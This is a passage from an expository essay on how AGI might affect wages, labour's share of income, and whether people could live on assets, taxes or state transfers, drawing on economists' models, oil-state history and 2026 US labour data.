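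He doesn't think it could do so for ever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, the number of AI workers keeps growing while land and energy remain scarce, so wages fall, as they did before the Industrial Revolution when populations outgrew their farmland. Wages then could not stay below subsistence for long, because starvation reduced the number of workers. AI workers need only energy and hardware, so competition with them could push wages below what a person needs to survive.

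Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses, not results of the formula. The argument about physical limits is much stronger than the 20-year forecast, but it concerns a time that might be centuries away. Even if wages fall that low, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect in *Life after work* (2025) that people will live far better than they do now, on income from sources other than wages.

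### Are people like horses?

In 1983 Wassily Leontief, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, asked whether machines could replace workers as they had replaced horses (Edwards 2026). The number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to Albrecht's *You are not a horse* (2026). By 1960 only about 3 million farm horses and mules remained.

Horse employment rose for a long time before it fell, so anyone who looked only at the employment figures would have had eighty years of evidence that machines were good for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how canals and many other inventions made horses more productive, and how horses were put to work elsewhere when railways took over some of their work. The internal combustion engine, however, could replace them in almost everything. In 1915 a tractor sales booklet still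 assured readers that some horses would always be necessary.

*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) gives three reasons why people differ from horses. The first is that engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything, whereas AI is much further ahead of people at some tasks than at others. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes only if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. Even workers with and without a college education fall well short of that, so Tabarrok thinks people and AI are unlikely to be perfect substitutes. If they are not, adding AI lets people specialise and produce more. He concedes that their wages could still fall if the prices of the goods they make fall faster than their output grows.

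People can also use technology to produce more, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. People own the machines and will spend some of the proceeds on things that other people make, while horses got none of the wealth that tractors created. Tabarrok can imagine this going wrong in at least two ways. Robots might match people without adding much to growth, or AI might produce status goods in virtual worlds that absorb most of everyone's income.

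Albrecht argues that demand for human labour would reach zero only if no dollar anyone spent paid for human work at any point in the supply chain, from the coffee farm to the person who cleans the café. He thinks this very unlikely. When automation makes one thing cheaper, people spend the savings on something else, and so far much of that money has gone to services that use a lot of human labour. If AI took over 85 per cent of the economy completely, and at least 30 per cent of the spending on the rest went to human workers, the labour share would be at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent.

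That is enough to refute the claim that people will earn nothing. But both percentages are assumptions, and a labour share of 4.5 per cent would be a drastic change. If workers now receive about 60 per cent of income, the economy would have to grow more than thirteenfold for a 4.5 per cent share to match their total pay today. Albrecht also points out that labour's share is higher in the industries that buy the most software than in those that buy the least, 67 per cent against 55. That is real evidence against simple fears of automation, but those industries still need people for everything the software can't do, much as the canals needed horses.

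### Pay as saved compute

Tabarrok's first reply is effective against Barnett's argument, which treats AI workers as extra people. It is less effective against Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), in which wages stop growing with the economy even if machines are far better at some tasks than at others. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

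His model begins with the amount of any one kind of work that gets done, X. People can do it, or machines can:

X = L + Q/α

For each kind of work, L is the human labour used and Q is the compute used. One unit of labour does one unit of work, and α is the compute machines need to do the same amount. If α is infinite, no amount of compute can do that work. Total output depends on how much of each kind of work is done, with constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output.

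Restrepo assumes that the economy develops AGI, so that α eventually settles at a finite number for every kind of work, and that total compute grows without limit. Compute here includes the energy that machines need for physical jobs. Under these assumptions, people may still do some of the work, because leaving it to them may be cheaper where α is very high.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, has to expand if output is to keep growing, because otherwise its value rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay at its present level without its price rising excessively. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and academic economics as examples.

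As compute grows, machines end up doing at least part of all bottleneck work, although people may still work alongside them. Suppose people alone repair the power grid while machines do everything else. If compute grows a hundredfold but the number of people doesn't, the shortage of repairs holds back the whole economy. One more repair becomes enormously valuable, and eventually it becomes worthwhile to move some compute into repairs. The same happens with every other bottleneck. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, even though the theory seems to imply that machines should specialise in some of the bottleneck work and people in the rest. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, it makes both goods and its costs set the prices, as the AI systems did in the cooking example.

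From then on, people and compute are interchangeable. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, someone who does one unit of work frees α units of compute for use elsewhere. The economy behaves as if it simply had that much more compute. Because of constant returns, output is proportional to the total:

Y = A × (Q + S)

Q is now all the machine compute in the economy, S is all the compute that people save by working, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. In a typical model of the economy before AGI, labour and compute multiply each other's effect, so extra computers make workers more valuable. In this model, their effects are only added together, so extra computers don't make workers more valuable.

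A worker who saves α units of compute adds A × α to output, so in a competitive market the wage is A × α. People earn the most in whichever of the tasks open to them has the highest α. Those who do supplementary work that machines don't do earn less than A × α, because at a higher wage it would be cheaper to use machines. The labour share can't exceed S ÷ (Q + S). Q grows without limit while S stays bounded, so the share tends towards zero.

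Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. If 8 billion people each save the lower amount of compute by working, together they save 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second. In a fully automated economy with 10²⁶ operations per second of machine compute, the labour share is at most 8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10²⁶ + 8 × 10²⁵), or about 44 per cent. If machine compute then grows to 10²⁸, the limit falls to 0.8 per cent. Output grows 56-fold, while each worker's earnings stay the same.

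Restrepo puts present machine compute at about 10²¹, so it would have to grow 100,000-fold to reach even the first of these economies. If it doubled every year, that would take about 17 years, and the next hundredfold increase would take about seven more. The brain estimate is also a crude stand-in for α. If the figure were 10¹⁸ operations per person, the labour share would still be 44 per cent when machine compute reached 10²⁸.

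In this simple case, the labour share also equals the share of output that would be lost without people, which Cotra proposed as a measure of automation. If everyone stopped working, output would fall by 44 per cent in the first economy but by only 0.8 per cent in the second, even though people there may have jobs and decent pay. Restrepo's title refers to this small loss.

### While machines are still getting more efficient

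The example assumes that α has stopped falling. While engineers are still reducing the compute needed for the same work, the wage depends on which kinds of work they make more efficient.

If α falls tenfold for every kind of work, a unit of compute produces ten times as much, so A rises tenfold and the wage, A × α, stays the same. The labour share still drops, because each person's work saves less compute than before.

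People do worse if progress is concentrated in their own work. Suppose the economy has two kinds of work, spending always divides equally between them, and people can do only the second. If α for that work falls to a quarter of its previous value, A doubles and the wage halves (2 × ¼). Anyone who could switch to the first kind of work would instead earn twice the original wage. The table applies these cases to the economy with 10²⁶ operations per second of machine compute.

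| Change from the starting economy | Output | Wage | Highest possible labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 44% |
| 100 times as much machine compute | 56 | 1 | 0.8% |
| α falls tenfold for all work | 6 | 1 | 7% |
| α falls to a quarter, only in people's own work | 1.3 | 0.5 | 17% |

The last row may be closest to what office workers will face first. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill. Cheaper computing can account for part of such a fall, so the figure isn't a direct measure of α. These benchmarks also have little to do with physical work such as lifting patients or mending roofs.

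Workers can also lose income at the moment their work is automated. As long as only people can do some bottleneck task, those who can do it earn a scarcity premium. If compute is plentiful when machines learn the last task open to a group of workers, that premium disappears at once. If compute is scarce, companies wait to automate until they have enough of it to make automation worthwhile. By then the wage already equals the cost of using a machine, so workers see no sudden drop in pay. Restrepo thinks the real transition could combine both patterns.

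### Objections to Restrepo's model

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than they did before AGI, even as labour's share of income falls. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce things the old way and earn their old wages.

The people in that zone would need somewhere to live and grow food. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, note that output may depend on things that neither people nor compute can easily make, such as rare earth minerals. If so, the argument for the no-AI zone fails, because its farmers would have to compete with data centres for land. Restrepo accepts this, but he thinks AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, which would help only people who own something to rent out. Here his model comes close to Barnett's, and I think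 the claim that wages can't fall is the weakest part of Restrepo's model.

Thompson and colleagues also question Restrepo's choice to compare full automation with an economy that has none. Workers today already live with a good deal of automation, and going from here to full automation might make them worse off, particularly if machines take over the most expert parts of their jobs.

Another objection is that people change what they buy as they get richer, spending a larger share of their money on things like health care, education and entertainment. Under constant returns, a society that became ten times richer would simply buy ten times as much of everything. Some goods also require a human to be involved. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where people pay to see human struggle and achievement.

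Restrepo answers that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is always available, and asks whether people would really insist on a human. He also doubts that parents would keep a sick child from superhuman doctors because those doctors lacked human warmth. The argument is fairly convincing for medicine, where the patient mainly wants to get better, but much less so for football.

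Thompson and colleagues admit that the economy could keep growing even if machines never replaced athletes. So Restrepo's account of growth still holds, but the labour share depends on how much of their growing income people choose to spend on athletes and the like. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (October 2026) uses a different model to show that labour income can survive even as the range of tasks that need people shrinks to nothing, if people become productive enough in the remaining tasks or capital grows fast enough.

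The last objection is that automation could take a long time. Compute may not grow as Restrepo assumes. The annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013. Some tasks may also need vast amounts of compute. Thompson and colleagues cite a computer vision study which found that, even if the cost of automation halved every year, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades in work that machines could already do.

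Part of this evidence is out of date. One example of a hard task was the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI score in 2025 was 16 per cent. Leading models have since largely solved it. Epoch AI also measured a 13-fold annual fall in cost, which is much faster than halving, though installing a camera system in a bakery involves costs that a benchmark doesn't. Slow growth in compute could give workers decades more time, but the long-run outcome in Restrepo's model would be the same unless compute stopped growing.

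### Work that people want people to do

The most hopeful case for human work is that customers will go on wanting it for its own sake. Alex Imas, who teaches at the University of Chicago and directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, makes this case in the spring 2026 essay *What will be scarce?* Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value partly depends on a person having provided them, from live music to nursing, teaching and hospitality.

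Imas opens with Starbucks, which has long had the technology to make coffee with fewer people. The company automated more and more, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its customers turned out to care about handwritten notes and a comfortable place to sit.

A broader reason comes from history. In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers were in farming; now fewer than 2 per cent are. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent their growing incomes on other things, and workers moved into the industries that supplied them. Imas cites a 2021 study in which Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attribute over 75 per cent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and less than 25 per cent to changes in prices. If AI makes people richer and richer people want more human attention, demand for the relational sector will grow.

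Imas and his colleagues also ran experiments on why people want such things. Participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when told that a random group of others would be unable to buy it, even though the product was the same and nobody would know who had bought it. In another experiment, people bid 44 per cent more for a print by a human artist if it was the only copy, but only 21 per cent more for one made with AI. Imas thinks buyers see anything AI makes as easy to reproduce. The desire to have what others can't is hard to satisfy, so spending on human-made things could keep growing long after people have all the ordinary goods they want.

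He writes that the labour share may well fall from its present level, but that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy.

Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, takes the idea seriously enough to improve on it before rejecting it. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he measures a person's satisfaction with a simple formula:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

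K is the amount of machine-made goods the person has, and L is the amount of human-made goods. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods only 1, so this person places little value on human-made goods. Human labour is limited, so suppose L stays at 1 while machines multiply and K grows. Suppose also that prices reflect how much satisfaction one more unit of each good provides. The labour share of spending is then 12 per cent when K is 2, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. By that point another machine-made shirt is worth almost nothing, so nearly all spending goes to human-made goods such as concerts.

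Trammell doubts this will happen, mainly because machines will also invent new things to buy. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predicts that people will soon have all the horses, cheese and yurts they want, and will spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, the share of income that goes to singers is still close to zero. People wanted cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Similarly, original Coca-Cola made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today. Many people still like it, but companies have invented many other drinks.

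To include new inventions, he replaces the fixed limit of 10 with a number N that rises as new goods appear:

satisfaction = N × (1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

If K and N are both 10, and L is still 1, the labour share is 9 per cent. If K and N both rise to 100, it falls to 1 per cent, even though the taste for human-made goods hasn't changed. Which formula is right depends on whether new machine-made goods arrive quickly enough to keep people interested.

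Human-made goods also take up time. Someone at a human concert can't enjoy far better machine-made entertainment at the same time, so people might turn down the concert even if it were free. People will also spend money on other things that stay scarce, such as natural beaches and minerals, which leaves less for human labour. Some rich people may also care more about accumulating wealth than spending it. They would save more than everyone else, so in the long run they would do most of the economy's spending.

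Imas replies that singers and ballerinas are the wrong examples. In the interview with Patel, he describes a doctor whose tasks have all been automated except telling patients their diagnosis and supporting them. If patients will pay extra for that, the doctor still has a job. In the essay, he notes that the more relational sectors already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, and that today's billionaires spend heavily on handmade clothes and original art.

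We can't learn much from either fact about an economy with AGI. People hire nurses today partly because no robot can do the job, so we can't tell from nurses' wages how much of their pay is for being human. Billionaires' spending shows what people buy when they have more money but the same goods to choose from, as a comment under Imas's essay, evidently by Trammell, points out. A rich person's spending in medieval England would have been a poor guide to how Americans spend their money now.

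It would help to know how much extra people will pay for a human when a machine does the job equally well, but Imas himself says there is hardly any evidence on this for most jobs. Until someone collects it, I find Trammell's argument somewhat stronger, because economies have reliably invented new things for people to want for centuries. He allows that he may be wrong, and it is hard to picture people losing interest in human football.

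Trammell adds that the labour share could hold up only because of a few famous entertainers, which would not help anyone else. His forecast is about the labour share rather than wages. He thinks wages may well rise after machines can do everything people do, but could also fall to zero.

### The labour market in late 2026

American employment figures don't yet show anything like the end of paid work. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) puts the unemployment rate at 4.0 per cent in November 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add around 90,000. That loss is tiny, and monthly figures vary widely. *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026) shows a loss of 156,000 in February and a gain of 214,000 in March.

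Unemployment fell partly because people left the labour market. Statisticians count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, and the labour force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the share of adults in work at 59.3 per cent. These figures alone don't distinguish people who have retired from people who have given up on finding a job.

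Analysts read the same report in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", because employers can't add many jobs when nearly everyone who wants one has one. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests that employers may be holding back because of high interest rates and inflation. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers to add 13,000 jobs.

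Researchers who look for AI's effect in particular occupations face a similar problem. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a 2026 study by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI. But the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the two researchers think rising interest rates fit the timing better.

Pay gives a little more reason for concern. Hourly wages rose by 3 per cent in the year to November while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7 per cent less than a year earlier. Unless output per hour also fell, workers probably received a smaller share of what they produced, although this rough comparison leaves out benefits such as health insurance.

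Whether the labour share has fallen over the long term depends on how it is measured. It fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, according to official figures in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). Imas told Patel that the accounting rules changed over those decades, and that one economist who held them constant found no fall. Even if the decline is real, most of it happened before today's AI existed. It also needn't mean that workers are losing out, since *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation would lower the labour share but raise average wages.

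Low unemployment is weak evidence about the long run. In Restrepo's model, everyone who wants work can have it, at a wage equal to the value of the compute they save, even when labour's share of income is 0.8 per cent. Unemployment figures also leave out displaced workers who take worse jobs. According to Imas, when American telephone companies automated their switchboards between about 1920 and 1940, most of the operators found other work, but it paid less.

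## What would people live on, and how secure would it be?

Telephone operators who lost their jobs to automatic switchboards could look for other work. But if wages stopped supporting most people, they would have to live on their own assets, government payments or gifts from the rich. These sources of income differ mainly in who can cut them off.

A shareholder has a legal claim to part of a company's profits and can enforce it in court. But the court belongs to the state, and governments have often taken property through nationalisation, land reform or inflation. People who live on government payments can lose them whenever a parliament passes a new budget. People who live on gifts have no claim to more once the donor loses interest, unless the donor has handed over assets and not just income. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect charitable trusts to receive a growing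 share of the world's income, especially trusts that commit to spending slowly.

### If AI systems own nothing

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that the end of wages wouldn't make humanity poor. If AI systems do all the work but have no wages or property, everything they produce belongs to their owners. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among them could push those wages down to roughly the cost of running the hardware, much as in Barnett's argument. If AI wages stayed high, governments could tax away more than half and give the money to people. Davidson also expects people to have AI advisers that invest for them, so nobody would need to understand the new economy to profit from it.

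The accounting is correct, but it applies only to humanity's total wealth, which would be the same whether one person owned every robot in the world or everyone owned an equal share. Davidson accepts this and expects economic power to become much more concentrated.

Jan Kulveit and David Duvenaud, who helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*, think that even the total isn't safe. Kulveit argues that ownership can become a formality. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from offices that collected customs for medieval kings. Those kings had a large say in what the offices collected and could spend the proceeds. The present king has no say in the taxes and can't spend them, though they are still collected in his name. Companies run by AI might likewise go on earning profits in their shareholders' names, even if the shareholders had no control over the companies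 and couldn't spend the money.

Duvenaud points out that the best investments may be closed to ordinary people. In 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good the financial advice they received. Companies like these may sell shares to the public later, but by then small investors will have missed the years of fastest growth. Davidson replies that these restrictions favour people with access over people without it, which concentrates wealth but doesn't transfer it from people to machines.

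They also disagree about whether property would be less secure than it is today. Kulveit thinks people in Britain and America overrate how stable property is, because it lasts only as long as the state enforces it. Davidson asked why that should matter more in future, since property has always depended on the state. Duvenaud answered that without wages everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who might starve if they lost their pension, whereas someone who can still work won't starve if they lose their savings.

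This reply is strong because it holds even if confiscation becomes no more likely. A household with a 1 per cent chance of losing its assets each year has about a 40 per cent chance of losing them at some point in fifty years. Today most families would recover by working, but in an economy without wages they would need someone's help.

### What happened to the landowners

Europe's landed aristocracy once held most of the continent's wealth and much of its political power, but other people got most of the new wealth that industry created. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, uses this as a warning for anyone who plans to live on investments. The growth was in canals, railways, steel mills and factories, and most of it went to new firms. Their founders often began with a small loan and reinvested the profits, so they didn't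 need much of the aristocrats' money. Someone who had bought shares in every established business would have missed most of the growth. An index fund today has the same weakness, because it holds large listed companies and very few startups.

Readers of the essay disputed the history. One said that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the few families who kept their titles, whereas nobles made up perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of Europe's population in the eighteenth century. Neither had figures on what became of a typical landowning family. But a family can lose almost all of its share of national wealth and still live in a large house, which would be only relative disempowerment.

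The landowners also lost out to other people, whereas humanity as a whole would lose its wealth only if AI systems owned property or controlled it in practice. Another reader argued that this wouldn't happen if AI systems were reliably loyal to their owners. Similarly, aristocrats with half of all capital would have had no reason to fall behind if half of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to making them richer.

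Much therefore depends on whether the law lets AI systems own property. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, expects AI systems to end up owning all capital if they are allowed to own any, because the ones that people instruct to seek the highest returns will get them. But he also thinks AI systems without property rights would find it hard to do business. Davidson's accounting holds only if governments forbid AI ownership despite that drawback, or tax AI owners heavily.

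### How far would people's savings go?

The poorest half of American households had a combined net worth of $4.28 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%*. A 5 per cent return on that would be about $214 billion a year. If the same households earn $4 trillion a year in wages, or about $60,000 each, that return would replace about a twentieth of their pay.

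Now assume that machines do all the work, that the economy still produces $30 trillion a year, and that all of it goes to the owners of assets. The poorest half held 2.5 per cent of American net worth in late 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%*. If they received the same share of output, they would have $0.75 trillion a year. The growth needed to bring that up to their old wages is

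growth = wages ÷ (share of assets × output) = 4 ÷ (0.025 × 30) ≈ 5.3

so the economy would have to become 5.3 times as large. At 3 per cent growth a year that would take 57 years, and at 30 per cent a little over six.

Even this is generous. Trammell and Patel estimate that the poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, and better robots don't make an ordinary house in Kansas City earn more. Companies will gain, but the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* puts the poorest half's holding at only 1.1 per cent in early 2026. If that were their share of output, the economy would have to grow twelvefold.

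Even without growth, a tax could replace the wages. The table shows the tax on all capital income that would give the poorest half $4 trillion a year, including the capital income they keep after tax.

| Share of capital income going to the poorest half | Growth needed without a tax | Tax rate if only they are paid | Tax rate if everyone gets an equal payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5.3-fold | 11% | 23% |
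| 1.1% | 12-fold | 12% | 25% |

These rates are high but not outlandish. They don't cover schools, hospitals and defence, which taxes on wages now help to fund, and they don't account for any investment that the tax discourages. If the economy grew tenfold and the poorest half still received $4 trillion, a tax of less than 3 per cent would be enough, even with equal payments to everyone. Mowshowitz also argues that a very small tax would be enough in a world that rich, provided someone can enforce it.

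Private giving could in principle cover the cost of $4 trillion a year. A fund earning 5 per cent would need $80 trillion to pay that out, which is nearly half of American households' current wealth. If their wealth grew tenfold, it would be about a twentieth.

The table doesn't show another problem with relying on growth without a tax. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so growth alone would give them no income from assets. The others would need to keep their share of the nation's assets as the total grew, which means reinvesting as large a part of their income as the rich do. A household that has lost its wages and gets $11,000 a year from its assets, the average in the 2.5 per cent case, will spend all of it and have nothing left to reinvest.

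### Would wealth keep concentrating?

Trammell and Patel think inequality would grow without limit unless governments stopped it. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Like most economists, they think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated hammers, each one earned less and the people who could use them earned more. Robots that can swing the hammers remove this check, which is also why labour's share of income disappears in Restrepo's model.

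After that, whoever saves the most and earns the best returns gains a permanent lead in wealth. The best returns are increasingly in private companies, which are mostly open only to large investors. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time of the transition, or to whichever of their heirs saved the most.

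The outlook is worse for poor countries. They have caught up by combining cheap labour with imported machinery, and that stops working when labour adds nothing to production. Few of them could tax AI companies, because the companies are based elsewhere. Some have minerals or oil, but natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and foreigners own much of them, including about half of South Africa's. In the American example above, the poorest half live in the same country as the owners, under a government that can tax those owners. Most people in the world don't, and they would depend on foreign taxpayers or donors.

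Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that this endpoint requires capital to earn a high return for ever, however much of it there is. AI hardware loses value quickly because next year's is better. If it loses 30 per cent a year and savers want another 3 per cent for waiting, people will keep adding machines only while new ones earn more than 33 per cent a year. Once returns fall below that, perhaps because land runs short, capital's share of income might settle at 70 or 80 per cent. Workers would then get 20 or 30 per cent, which is half or less of their current share.

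Albrecht's criticism of Trammell and Patel's remedy matters more for anyone who would live on transfers. They want a steep, progressive, worldwide tax on capital. Suppose savers insist on earning 4 per cent after tax. With a 50 per cent tax, a machine has to earn 8 per cent before anyone will pay for it. Machines that would have earned 5 or 6 per cent never get built, workers have less equipment, and their wages fall. So the tax would hurt workers while they still earned wages. People who no longer earn anything would avoid that harm, but fewer machines would also mean less income to tax. Albrecht notes that governments could tax consumption or land instead. Trammell and Patel have since added that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, wouldn't discourage saving, but they think it would let ownership keep concentrating.

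Owners can also move their capital abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries. When one country raises its tax, all new investment goes to the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of it as the other after around a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent, as it might when robots build robots, this takes no more than a year. The country that attracts the most capital may soon be too powerful for the others to punish. Land and other natural resources can't be moved abroad, but a tax on them can't raise more than they earn. At 5 per cent of income, that is less than half of the lowest tax rate in the table.

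### Would a state pay people it didn't need?

A country that can afford to support its citizens may still choose not to. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that states look after people because their work brings in revenue and because they can threaten the government's hold on power through elections or revolt. A government that relies on income tax has a financial reason to build schools, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. It loses that reason if its revenue comes from AI companies instead.

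The argument extends the theory of the rentier state, which lives on income from a resource, usually oil, and so needs its citizens less. Drago and Laine think AI would make the problem worse than oil does. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to educate people for other industries, and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75 per cent.

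Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, adds in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that citizens might become a nuisance to the state. If they can't earn anything, they can improve their position only by campaigning for larger payments, and they have all day to do it. They are "like a bunch of baby birds cheeping" because, unlike people who create their own wealth, they share a fixed pot of transfers, and one person can gain only if others get less. He admits that they might also join forces and win a bigger pot.

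Oil states are the closest thing to a test, and they have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Each received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

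Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat bought their people off with welfare, as Oman's did, and most of the Gulf monarchies fit the pattern. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a state with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. If they are right, the Gulf monarchies' welfare spending is a poor guide to how a state would treat people who had no hope of revolting successfully.

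The Gulf also counts against the simplest version of their theory. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners are the great majority of residents and do nearly all the private-sector work. The state needs them far more than it needs its own citizens, but they get little beyond a wage, while citizens get subsidies, housing and secure government jobs. Citizens get these because they belong to the political community, and their case shows that people can live well for decades on money they didn't earn, from governments they can't vote out.

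Norway has done best of all. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or more than $300,000 per person. But it had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. It still gets most of its revenue from other sources, including taxes on work, so we don't know how it would treat citizens it didn't need.

Alaska comes closer to a pure transfer from machines to people. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and has paid a dividend to every resident since 1982, and it has had no personal income tax since 1980. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and each resident received $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that the dividend had no special protection over other spending in the budget. Voters then elected a governor who promised full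 payments, but the legislature did not go back to the old formula. Alaskans had votes, courts and a popular programme, and they still lost about half of the 2016 payment. For most of them the dividend was a bonus on top of wages, but people who lived on it would have been in serious trouble.

Statistical studies disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic. But countries differ in many other ways, and one reader of Drago and Laine complained that two of their examples, Norway and the Congo, are too unlike each other to prove anything about resources. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800. It found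 that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on resources, and some of its results suggested the opposite. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only from the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income that had gone to foreign companies.

Some later work points to a middle position. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those already fairly democratic did not. Malik, in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, argues that research on the Middle East has overstated the role of oil, since governments there also rely on foreign aid, remittances and privileges they create by manipulating the economy. These studies give some reason to fear that AI revenue would strengthen existing autocrats, but the evidence that it would turn an established democracy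 against its own citizens is much weaker. Mowshowitz, though otherwise worried about the outcome, also doubts in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the link between taxation and representation is crucial.

None of these countries could do without human soldiers and officials, so they can't show what happens when a state needs nobody. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even then. They suggest that people might keep some power because they could still do damage, and that redistribution would be easier in one respect, since governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. Kulveit finds the argument about damage unconvincing, because biological weapons endanger people more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. A government that feared such attacks would also have a reason to keep fewer citizens.

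### When land and energy become scarce

Duvenaud expects the early years to be pleasant. Goods and services become cheap, and people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling elsewhere. The danger he sees comes later, when that economy has grown so large that land or power runs short and people have to bid against machines for it.

Rising incomes don't protect people if the price of necessities rises faster. A household with $60,000 a year might spend $15,000 of it on the land and energy behind its food, home and heating. If its income grows by 5 per cent a year while data centres and solar farms push up the cost of land and energy by 10 per cent a year, then after 30 years it would have about $259,000 a year, and the same land and energy would cost about $262,000. If other prices hadn't changed, its income could buy four times as many machine-made goods as before,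 but it would no longer cover that land and energy, so the household's disempowerment would be absolute as well as relative.

Natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of income now, and Trammell and Patel see few signs that this share is rising. They expect it to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world, but they think that may be a long way off. Farming already takes up nearly half of the planet's habitable land, so an economy that kept expanding on Earth would eventually compete with farming for land.

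A household that owned its land and energy supply outright would be protected from rising land and energy prices, as long as it kept its title and didn't owe a tax based on the land's market value. Everyone else's security would depend largely on how the government set their payments. A fixed sum, or one tied to the price of manufactured goods, would fall behind rising rents. A dividend from a tax on land and energy would rise with rents. It would be too small to live on at first, while resources earn 5 per cent of income, but it would grow when people needed it most.

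Duvenaud fears that even owners might not be safe. He imagines a family living in great comfort on an acre of land and contributing nothing. The same acre and sunlight could run perhaps millions of digital minds, and the government or the rest of society begins to see the family as "criminally decadent". The family could then lose its land because others no longer think it deserves to keep it, and a deed protects an owner only while the state is willing to honour it.

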